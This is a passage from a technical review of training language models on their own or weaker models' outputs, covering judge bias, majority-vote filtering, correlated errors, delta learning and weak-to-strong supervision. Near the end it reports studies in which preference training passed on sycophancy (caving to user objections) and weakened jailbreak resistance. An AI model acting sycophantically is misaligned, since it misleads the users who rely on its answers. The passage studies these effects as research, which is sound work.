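Small models seem especially prone to the problem. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts disagreed. They disagreed on 25.3% of the pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Because the judges could also declare a tie, random verdicts would disagree two thirds of the time, so Llama3-8B did worse than chance. In *LCES* (2025), a method for grading essays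 by comparison, Mistral-7B reversed 51.4% of its verdicts on one set of essays when the order changed. LLaMA2-13b is older than all of these models.

Position bias alone can't explain the ablation. A judge that always favoured the first response would let every pair through, giving the same 18% accuracy as the unfiltered run. Accuracy reached 28%, so unless the difference is due to luck, the judge must have rejected a fair number of pairs, and not at random. With a fixed order, position bias changes how strict the filter is. Favouring the first position lets more weak pairs through, while favouring the second removes some good pairs and keeps those in which π₁'s response is clearly better. We can't tell which happened without the acceptance rate.

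Judging also gets harder as the two responses become more alike. Feng and colleagues built an easy set, in which six models of very different ability answered each question, and a hard set, in which one capable model wrote all six answers. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard set. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that the gap in quality between responses affected position bias but the difference in length did not. Verdicts should therefore be less reliable in the second round of self-reinforcement, when both models have been trained. If they were, the effect on accuracy was small, perhaps because π₂ and π₁ were still more than ten points apart.

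π₁ judges between two responses, one of which is its own. Models tend to favour their own text, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that this may be part of a wider preference for text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge would have found likely. If so, judges partly reward familiarity instead of quality. Since π₁'s own responses are bound to be familiar to it, self-preference would raise the acceptance rate. The increase would be largest for π₁'s habitual mistakes, because a model that gets a riddle wrong when answering will often accept the same wrong answer when judging.

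*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a closely related effect by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Some graders overestimated the accuracy of models from their own developer by markedly more than that of other models.

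A model's judgement of its own answers carries some information. In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a model answer reasoning questions, asked it whether each answer was correct, and let it try once more if it said no. Accuracy rose on 11 of 12 tasks, though only by about two points on average, with a range from 0 to 5.3. These were small models by current standards, and the gains are consistent with a weak but real signal.

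Pang and colleagues then used such verdicts as training rewards and kept the original model as the judge throughout. Tong and colleagues had π₁ judge the first round but don't specify which model judged the second. If π₂ did, it chose the new training data just after learning to favour its own earlier choices.

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes a standard precaution in which developers run the judge twice with the order of the responses swapped and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. Adding this to self-reinforcement would have required only one more yes-or-no verdict per question, with a pair kept only if π₁'s response won in both positions.

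In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B chose the better answer in 78.6% of the pairs in RewardBench, a test for judges. When a verdict counted as correct only if it stayed the same after the answers were swapped, the score fell to 69.7%, so about one in nine of its correct verdicts had depended on the order. Feng and colleagues reduced inconsistency by 16.1% by having judges write a list of criteria before deciding. The criteria in Tong and colleagues' prompt may have had some of the same benefit, although people wrote them and they are the same for every question.

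### Agreement among a model's own answers

A majority vote avoids the judge's biases because it doesn't require comparing the quality of two texts. But it only works for answers that a program can match, which rules out most free-text explanations.

Huang and colleagues provided early evidence that training on majority answers works. Using 32 solutions per question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and no labels, they raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1% with a majority vote at test time. With a single answer per question, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost matching the original model's accuracy with a vote. Much of the improvement thus consisted of giving in one attempt the answer that the original model already produced most often over many attempts.

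The majority-vote filter set no minimum level of agreement, so wrong majority answers entered the training set along with right ones. It kept every solution that reached the majority answer, so a question with 30 matching solutions out of 32 contributed 30 training examples, and one with eight contributed eight. Wrong majorities tended to be small, so they made up a smaller share of the examples than of the questions.

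Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, made the weighting explicit and applied it to preference pairs. They sampled eight solutions to each question, took one with the most frequent answer as the chosen half and one with the least frequent answer as the rejected half. The pair's weight in the loss is

$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

where V is the number of votes for an answer, y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected solutions, and k is the number of samples. Take the restaurant problem from earlier, with its correct total of $108. If five solutions reach $108, two reach $96 and one reaches $106, the pair consists of a $108 solution and the $106 solution, with a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. If seven solutions reach $108 and one reaches $96, the weight is 0.75. In the first round they also dropped questions on which the leading answer had fewer than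 half the votes. The loss itself is DPO plus an SFT term for the chosen solution, and both parts carry the weight.

With Llama-3 8B as the base model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.17% to 61.03% after one round and 63.91% after two. The same kind of training with known answers reached 64.29%, so on this task the vote worked almost as well as the answer key. SFT on the majority solutions, as Huang and colleagues had done, reached 56.71% after two rounds. Preference training with the vote therefore raised accuracy more than SFT did, although the two methods also differ in the SFT term and the weights.

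To measure the effect of the weights, Prasad and colleagues also trained on the same pairs with every weight set to 1. On GSM8K the weights added 2.5 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they added 1.4 and 1.0. With a majority vote at test time, however, the unweighted model was a point better on MATH after the second round, which contradicts the paper's statement that the weighted version wins in all cases. The weights are useful, but most of the gain comes from the pairs themselves.

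They also compared votes with ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model, on all three of their datasets. ArmoRM more often ranked a wrong answer above a right one. Votes produced more ties, but tied pairs have a weight of zero, so they don't affect training.

Agreement can also be measured over time. Liang and colleagues trained a judge on its own verdicts, using a pseudo-label that combines the vote in the current pass with the labels from earlier passes. If the two cancel out, the pair does not affect training. Without the earlier labels, the average score of Qwen3-8B on five tests for judges fell from 73.5 to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's 70.9. Without the current vote, it fell only to 72.3. The current vote therefore contributed less than the earlier labels, perhaps because it mostly repeats the model's current judgments. Liang and colleagues used human labels to remove training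 pairs that the model already judged correctly in all eight attempts, so their claim to need no human annotation should be qualified.

### When two models agree on a wrong answer

Prasad and colleagues justify the vote by arguing that mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions rarely reach the same answer. The vote removes errors only to the extent that this is true. A slip in arithmetic can produce many different wrong totals, but a misreading of the question tends to produce the same one.

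A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose two models answer the same questions, perhaps a small model and a large one, and developers keep the questions on which they agree. One model is right 30% of the time and the other 56%, and their successes are independent. Both are right on 0.30 × 0.56 = 16.8% of questions, and both are wrong on 0.70 × 0.44 = 30.8%. Let c be the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The share of agreed answers that are correct is then

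$$\frac{0.168}{0.168 + 0.308\,c}$$

If the two models give the same answer 10% of the time when both are wrong, about 84% of the answers they agree on are right, which is much better than either model alone. That share falls to about 52% if their wrong answers match half the time.

When c is 52%, the agreed answers are less accurate than the stronger model's unfiltered answers. The weaker model agrees with the stronger one 30% of the time when the stronger one is right, and 0.70 × c of the time when it is wrong. Agreement is evidence of correctness only if 0.70 × c is less than 30%, so c must be below about 43%.

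Kim and colleagues measured how often models' wrong answers coincide in practice. On HELM, a public leaderboard, two models that both missed a multiple-choice question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. For two closely related Llama models, the rate was 97%. The table applies these rates to the example above.

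| Chance that two wrong answers coincide | Questions kept | Kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 84% |
| 42% (HuggingFace average) | 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 32% | 52% |
| 60% (HELM average) | 35% | 48% |
| 97% (two related Llama models) | 47% | 36% |

These rates are probably too high for open-ended mathematics, where an answer can be wrong in many more ways. The example also oversimplifies by assuming independence. Models tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones, which increases both kinds of agreement. Still, as wrong answers coincide more often, the filter clearly keeps more questions while the kept answers get worse, which is awkward for anyone monitoring a training run.

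Training models on each other's outputs can raise the rate at which wrong answers pass the agreement filter. Suppose one model tends to leave the appetizer out of a restaurant bill and gets $96, while another includes it but leaves it out when calculating the tip and gets $106. Their disagreement keeps the question out of the training set. If the second model then trains on a batch of the first model's solutions, it may learn to skip small items and get $96 as well. Neither model has become more accurate, but the question now passes the filter with a wrong answer, and the next round of training makes that answer more probable in both. Exchanging correct solutions also increases agreement, without doing harm, but the filter cannot distinguish between the two cases.

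Evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because Kim and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any on another's outputs. They found that models with the same developer or architecture shared more mistakes. The Llama pair with 97% consists of a language model and a vision model built on a closely related one. More accurate models also shared more of their remaining mistakes, even across developers, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

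Some shared mistakes reflect the questions more than the models, since even unrelated models will choose a wrong option that is very tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore subtracts the agreement expected from each question's popular wrong answers. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, some excess agreement remained. It was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common as for the pairs with the most (0.086 against 0.167 on the paper's scale). This suggests choosing a partner model that writes very differently. But the uncorrected rate is what matters for the purity of a training set, because a shared mistake makes a pseudo-label wrong whatever its cause.

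The same difficulty is greater when all the votes are samples from one model. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that majority voting can produce "spurious consensus" when candidate answers are highly correlated.

### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold removes every answer that scores below a cut-off. The score can be the share of votes, as in Prasad and colleagues' rule about half the votes, or it can be based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Token probabilities take less compute because they need only one answer per question. They are useful for removing low-confidence answers, but they don't remove mistakes made with high confidence.

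Prasad and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.8 between vote share, a measure of confidence, and accuracy across their datasets, but a correlation at the start of training may not last. Huang and colleagues had to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, from 0.7 to 1.2 to get the best results from a vote after self-training. They attribute this to a narrower spread of outputs. Prasad and colleagues found that the leading answer's vote share rose with each round, and for the second round they raised their cut-off from half the votes to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. A fixed cut-off would have become easier to pass even for questions on which the model was no more accurate.

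Liang and colleagues compared rewarding token confidence with rewarding agreement. Besides a reward based on the pseudo-label, their method has a small reward for written critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. With Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 68.2 on two tests. When they replaced the similarity reward with one for confidence in the last 128 tokens, the average fell to 65.4, and with one for confidence in the 128 least confident tokens, it fell to 65.5. Their main results imply an average of 66.7 with neither reward, so rewarding confidence was worse than leaving it out. They think the model learned to be confident whether or not it was right. Training directly on the confidence score is a harsher test than filtering by a threshold, but repeatedly selecting confident answers and training on them applies some of the same pressure.

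### Purity, quantity and difficulty

A stricter cut-off gives cleaner data but less of it. Prasad and colleagues measured this tradeoff on MATH by varying the number of votes the leading answer needed and checking the resulting pairs against the known answers. In the table, the margin is the accuracy of the chosen solutions minus that of the rejected ones. Multiplying the margin by the number of pairs gives the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of reversed pairs.

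| Votes needed (of 8) | Pairs | Margin | Surplus of correct pairs | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,700 | 18 points | about 1,200 | 15.44% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 44 points | about 1,060 | 16.34% |
| 4 | 1,800 | 57 points | about 1,030 | 17.36% |
| 6 | 700 | 68 points | about 480 | 14.76% |

The surplus explains most of the pattern. Going from one vote to four removes 4,900 pairs but reduces the surplus by fewer than 200. Nearly all the discarded pairs had two wrong solutions or two right ones, or cancelled each other out. Going from four votes to six removes another 1,100 pairs and reduces the surplus by about half that number. By then the filter mostly removes good data, and accuracy falls almost to the base model's 14.46%. Shorter training may cause some of the fall, since every run made at most ten passes over its data and a smaller set means fewer updates. The best cut-off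 probably also depends on the task and the model, so half the votes is not a general rule. Weighting avoids part of the problem because it reduces the influence of doubtful pairs without removing them. The later method RESTRAIN also relies on weighting answers.

Strict filters also change which questions remain. In the first round on GSM8K, about 5,300 of the 6,700 training questions produced a usable pair. On MATH, only about 600 of 6,700 did, and Prasad and colleagues added 1,200 model-written questions to make up some of the difference. The questions removed are mostly those on which the model has low confidence, which are also the ones it could learn the most from. Selecting questions that resemble labelled examples could narrow the training set in a similar way.

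Very easy questions are a problem for preference training because, if all eight solutions to a question agree, there is no other answer to reject. Prasad and colleagues therefore sampled eight more at a higher temperature to find one. The most useful questions are therefore those the model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong, and there are fewer of these as the model improves.

The effect on difficulty is clearest in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a whole grid. The model's grids matched so rarely that Prasad and colleagues lowered the first cut-off to two matching grids out of 16. The model trained on the test puzzles without their solutions, and its accuracy on the easy ones rose from 40.0% to 58.2% over two rounds. On the hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5% in the first round and stayed there in the second. A model with 0.4% accuracy will rarely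 produce the correct grid twice in 16 attempts, so the filter passed almost no correct solutions to the hard puzzles.

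## Why can a model learn from the difference between two weak answers?

In self-reinforcement, both answers in a typical pair were probably wrong, yet training on such pairs raised accuracy. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that in preference training, a model learns mainly from how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one (the "delta"). On this account, neither answer has to be as good as what the model can already write.

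One of their training pairs comes from a question about cupcakes. Dani brings two and a half dozen to a class of 27 students (including her), a teacher and an aide. Three students are ill, and everyone present has one. How many are left? The chosen answer, from a model with 3 billion parameters, counts 26 people and correctly gets 4. The rejected answer, from a model half that size, also works out that there are 30 cupcakes and 24 students, but it leaves out the two adults and gets 6. SFT on the chosen answer would teach all of it, including any bad habits of the small model that wrote it. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so whatever they have in common largely cancels out. Much of what remains is the step of counting the adults, and making that step more likely can help even a model that usually includes it.

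For the formal version, let μ(x, y) be the utility of answer y to question x, meaning whatever one wants more of, and let M be the model to improve. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, y_c) > μ(x, y_r) for the chosen answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r, that meet two conditions:

1. Low absolute utility: μ(x, y_c) is no higher than M's current capability, so SFT on the chosen answer harms M or at best does not help.
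2. Extrapolated gain: preference training on the pair improves M beyond μ(x, y_c).

This only claims that such pairs exist, so a pair that fails doesn't refute it. The more useful question is which pairs work.

Geng and colleagues began with a pilot experiment on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B on a public leaderboard. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

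### Two controlled experiments

Geng and colleagues controlled utility exactly by defining it as the number of bold section headings in an answer. They had Llama-3.2-3B write answers with a fixed number of headings, checked the count with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. The test prompts asked for bold sections without giving a number.

| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
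|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the model's heading count towards three, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two made it write far more headings than any answer in the training data. The DPO loss contains no target number, so the pairs teach the model to write more headings but not how many. Pairs with equal counts changed almost nothing, which rules out a general side effect of DPO. The average of 24.6 headings after training on answers with nine is odd, because imitating those answers should give about nine. A few answers with very many headings may have raised the average, but Geng and colleagues do not explain it.

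Their other controlled experiment was about general quality. Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B each answered 50,000 prompts, and the 8B model then trained on the results.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers preferred to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers preferred to its own | 63.2 |

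This is the closest available test of the assumption behind Tong and colleagues' loop. The chosen answers come from the model in training, so they can't be better than what it already writes. The rejected answers come from a model that is weaker on average (57.8 on the same benchmarks) but sometimes writes the better answer. Nobody checks which answer is right, so the only information in each pair is which model wrote which answer. Self-reinforcement has only this same information before its filter.

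The results suggest that a model can learn from the difference between two weak answers, but the evidence is limited. Seven of the eight benchmarks improved, but the average gain is only 0.4 points, and half of the net improvement comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Geng and colleagues also chose the training settings by accuracy on one of the eight benchmarks (GSM8K) and report one score per model, so a gain this small could be partly luck. The 1.1-point difference between training on normal and reversed pairs is better evidence that the direction of the preference matters.

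The small gain is in line with what Tong and colleagues got from unfiltered pairs. They got a much larger gain when they filtered the pairs and, in the first round, used a base model as the weaker partner. Both Llama models had already been trained on instructions, so their answers should differ less in basics such as staying on the question and finishing. Without those differences, the stronger model still seems able to learn from its advantage over the weaker one, but only modestly.

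### Small models in place of strong ones

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on the preference stage of Tülu 3. In the original recipe, models with up to 72 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers instead used two small models from the same family and always marked the larger one's answer as preferred. All runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model.

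| Preference data | Average of the model behind the chosen answers | Average of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various larger models | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset matched the expensive one. Its lead of 0.4 points over 11 benchmarks means little, because Geng and colleagues kept the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 team had done. Labelling the larger model's answer as the better one worked about as well as using GPT-4o as the judge. The two methods agreed on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave a score of 62.9. When the starting model was OLMo-2-7B-SFT, training on the cheap pairs gave 55.0 and training on the original pairs gave 54.8.

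However, "weak" describes these models only on average. On MATH, the SFT model scored 31.2 and Qwen 1.5B scored 41.6, so the SFT model's rise to 39.9 after training could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. GSM8K is clearer evidence, because Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2 there, almost ten points below the SFT model's 76.0, and training the SFT model to prefer its answers over those of the 0.5B model still raised the score to 79.8. In the best run, about a third of the total improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model judges chat answers. The starting model had also already learned from human and GPT-4o answers during SFT, so the recipe removes strong supervision from only one stage of training.

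### How different, and how good?

Geng and colleagues tested which pairs work by training on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the larger model's answer always the chosen one. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. The benefit grew with the difference between the average scores of the chosen and rejected answers, up to about 0.55, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data falls on the flat part of the same curve, which helps to explain why pairs that cost much less to produce could match it.

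SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one in training, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO helped even with answers from a weaker model, and DPO on the best pairs with chosen answers from the 3B model gave a larger gain than SFT on answers from the 72B model. The quality of the chosen answers still mattered for DPO, up to a point. When they came from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the SFT model, gains were smaller than the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers would predict. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones added little.

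A self-training loop meets this quality threshold automatically, because the chosen answers are the model's own. But the difference between the two answers may shrink over the rounds if the two models become more alike.

Two of the 21 combinations made the trained model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or the 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training, which DPO allows as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls further. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then pushes it away from good behaviour. They leave open what properties the difference between two answers needs besides its size.

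### Use in later models

The most prominent adopter is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where several members of Geng's team work. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models, describes preference pairs in which the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post by one of the developers, the Olmo 3 team converged on a method very similar to the one Hugging Face had used for SmolLM 3.

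A development version of the 7B reasoning model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. DPO's gains were largest in mathematics and code, but scores fell on three benchmarks, including IFEval, which dropped from 79.7 to 75.2. DPO also raised pass@k on the AIME mathematics competitions, up to the highest k tested (32), so it did more than make the model give its existing correct answers more often. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, after which the model that had been through DPO averaged 74.1 and the one that had not averaged 71.9, in one run each.

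This supports half of the hypothesis, because preference training succeeded where imitation failed. But Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model being trained. *Olmo 3* suggests that Qwen3 32B's answers were still weaker than the data that model had already trained on. Either way, each pair contains a strong answer and a very weak one, so the result doesn't test whether two weak answers are enough.

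For its models without long reasoning, Ai2 mixed such pairs with others that GPT-4.1 had judged. Ai2 later applied the 7B recipe to a 32B model, whose MATH score rose from 74.4 to 86.6 in the preference stage. Because the two kinds of pair were mixed, the gain can't be attributed to either kind alone.

Reusing the data on another model required a change to its training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. At first, DPO on Ai2's reasoning pairs made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, which did not happen with an ordinary dense model. After its developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning, though this was a weaker result than Olmo's.

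### A proof for a simpler model

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is the sign of the sum under the true weights θ*. A model's weights give a direction in d-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and θ*, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% (guessing) at 90°.

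A student θ₀ learns from two teachers. Teacher θ_c supplies the chosen labels and teacher θ_r supplies the rejected ones. All three vectors have length one, and α₀, α_c and α_r are the cosines of their angles to θ*. The chosen teacher must be better than the rejected one (α_c > α_r), but both can be worse than the student.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected one. If the teachers agree on an input, the two effects cancel and nothing changes. Only disagreements move the student.
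2. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction v = θ_c − θ_r.
3. Each teacher consists of a part along θ* and an error at right angles to it, so θ_c = α_cθ* + e_c and θ_r = α_rθ* + e_r. Subtracting them gives

$$v = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

4. The first term always points towards the truth, however bad both teachers are. In the second term, any error that the teachers share cancels.
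5. The error that remains does harm at the start only if it lines up with the student's own error, e₀. A little training therefore improves the student if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

6. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. If the teachers' errors have nothing to do with the student's, the last term is therefore close to zero, and κ is positive for most pairs of teachers.

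Geng and colleagues calculate that when the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs meet the condition if d is above 2,000.

Meeting the condition guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. If all three errors in this example are at right angles to one another, stopping at the best point takes the student from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training for about twice as long removes the gain, and training indefinitely takes the student to about 57%, below both teachers. If the teachers' errors instead point in the same direction as each other, still at right angles to the student's, most of the error cancels and the student reaches about 87% at the best stopping point. This is a good reason to take both answers from related models, as Geng and colleagues did, though they give a different reason.

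Self-training breaks the assumption in step 6, because the student is also the chosen teacher and their errors are identical. Setting θ_c = θ₀ turns the condition into

$$\alpha_0 \cos(\theta_0, \theta_r) > \alpha_r$$

If the weaker model's errors are unrelated to the student's, cos(θ₀, θ_r) equals α₀α_r. The left side of the condition is then α₀²α_r, which is less than α_r whenever the weaker model is better than chance, so training makes the student worse. This happens because moving the student away from the weaker model mostly moves it away from what that model gets right. For a student with 80% accuracy and a weaker model with 60%, the condition holds only if they give the same label on more than about 62.5% of inputs. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 58%.

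In this simple setting, then, a model can learn from the difference between its own answers and a weaker model's only if the weaker model makes many of the same mistakes, and more strongly. Two versions of one network are likely to meet this condition, as are two models from the Llama family. Shared mistakes are therefore useful here, even though they make an agreement filter less reliable.

The proof also assumes that a single direction separates the classes perfectly, that every step uses fresh inputs, and that training stops early enough. Its loss omits DPO's reference model and shrinking weights. It predicts that gains keep growing with the difference between the teachers, but in the experiments they levelled off, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. The proof is better read as explaining how learning from two weak teachers is possible than as predicting how language models will behave.

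### Amplifying the wrong difference

The main objection to delta learning is that training amplifies whatever separates the two answers, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. The bold-section experiment supports this objection as clearly as it supports the hypothesis. Producing 81 headings counts as a success under the chosen definition of utility, but it makes an answer useless. After training on pairs that consistently differed by one heading, one sample answer went from 5 bold sections to 89, with almost every word as its own heading.

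Real answers differ in many ways at once. When Geng and colleagues read through pairs from the two Qwen models, they found some in which only the larger model was right, but also some in which its answer was more detailed, or explained its reasoning where the smaller model gave just the answer. They also report that the chosen answers were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), so the trained model can't have improved simply by learning to write more. The rejected answers may be longer because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. If so, the pairs also teach the model not to repeat itself, as the first round of self-reinforcement probably did.

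A model can also learn from a difference that is not visible in the individual answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For the 7B Olmo 3 model without long reasoning, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Training only on pairs in which Qwen3 32B's answer was preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's gave a rate of 35%, and reversing those pairs gave 0.6%. The 32B model itself gives in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model, and the Olmo model had learned this difference.

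The pattern held across 15 students that Blank and colleagues trained on pairs from different models. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference methods had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase. The result covers only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of question, but it comes from data that developers used.

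Not every trait follows the teachers this closely. Geng and colleagues found that their best pairs lowered the model's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. But Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, and training on answers from those two models still lowered the score to 82.0. They suspect that the prompts, which came from Tülu 3, caused some of the decline, since training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1.

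The usual controls, reversed and equal pairs, show that the direction of the preference causes the change, but they don't show what the preference consists of. A better control would be to match the answers on length and format and measure how much of the gain remains.

Filtering works if the unwanted difference is concentrated in identifiable pairs. Ai2 describes an analysis of Olmo's preference data that traced the model's worse handling of harmful requests to the training answers, and a fix that kept the broader gains. The same analysis found that preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which no one would have thought to test for. But filtering failed for sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of it in the data, and removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as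 most responsible did not reduce it. The signal was spread so thinly across the data that training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full effect.

Blank and colleagues instead suggest matching the teachers, so that the models behind the chosen and rejected answers are about equally sycophantic. This could mean having a judge pick answers from a large pool of models. The judged half of Olmo's data did cause less than half of the increase. But matching teachers directly requires knowing which trait to look for, and a judged pool requires a strong judge, which delta learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

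Self-reinforcement can't easily use a pool, because in each round one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. This is the same arrangement that passed on sycophancy most strongly. Tong and colleagues could still train only on pairs in which both answers are of similar length and end with a valid option. If accuracy still rose by ten points, formatting would no longer be a plausible explanation.

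## Can a smaller model's answers train a larger one?

Delta learning trains a larger model on preference pairs that include a small model's answers. A simpler approach is to fine-tune the larger model to reproduce those answers. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 with base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

Besides the small supervisor and the large student that learns from its labels, each experiment has a ceiling: the same large model fine-tuned on true labels, as an estimate of the best the student could do. Burns and colleagues score the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

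$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

With the supervisor at 60%, the student at 70% and the ceiling at 80%, the PGR is 50%. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its flaws, gets a PGR of 0.

| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term for confidence |
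| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Unsupervised fine-tuning beforehand |

The student beats its supervisor because its pretraining makes many correct labels easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes, and training usually ends before it has learned all of those mistakes. With unlimited data, SFT should teach it every one of them.

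Suppose that on a two-class task the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student reproduces 95% of the supervisor's correct labels and 60% of its wrong ones. The student then corrects the supervisor's label on 12% of all examples (0.30 × 0.40) and introduces errors on 3.5% (0.70 × 0.05), so its accuracy is 78.5%. It agrees with the supervisor on 84.5% of examples, more often than the supervisor is right, so it must have copied some mistakes. Burns and colleagues found such excess agreement on all three tasks.

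When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak raised PGR by 15 points, but finding the peak requires the true labels, which the method is supposed to do without. The confidence term has a similar effect without using true labels. It rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the supervisor's label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues note that the term suits tasks with a fixed set of labels and doesn't extend naturally to written solutions.

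### Agreement first, then preference pairs

Yang and colleagues wanted a method that works for mathematical reasoning. Their large model was Llama2-70b, and they tried three small ones: Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. They fine-tuned each small model on 7,000 GSM8K problems or 6,000 MATH problems with true solutions. They set aside an equal number of other questions, without answers, for the large model.

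The agreement stage selects data for SFT:

1. The small model solves every question.
2. The large model solves the same questions, with four of the small model's solutions in its prompt as worked examples. Yang and colleagues pick the four at random, so some may be wrong.
3. They keep the questions on which the two final answers match.
4. They fine-tune the large model on the small model's solutions to those questions, on its own solutions, or on both, which gives three versions.
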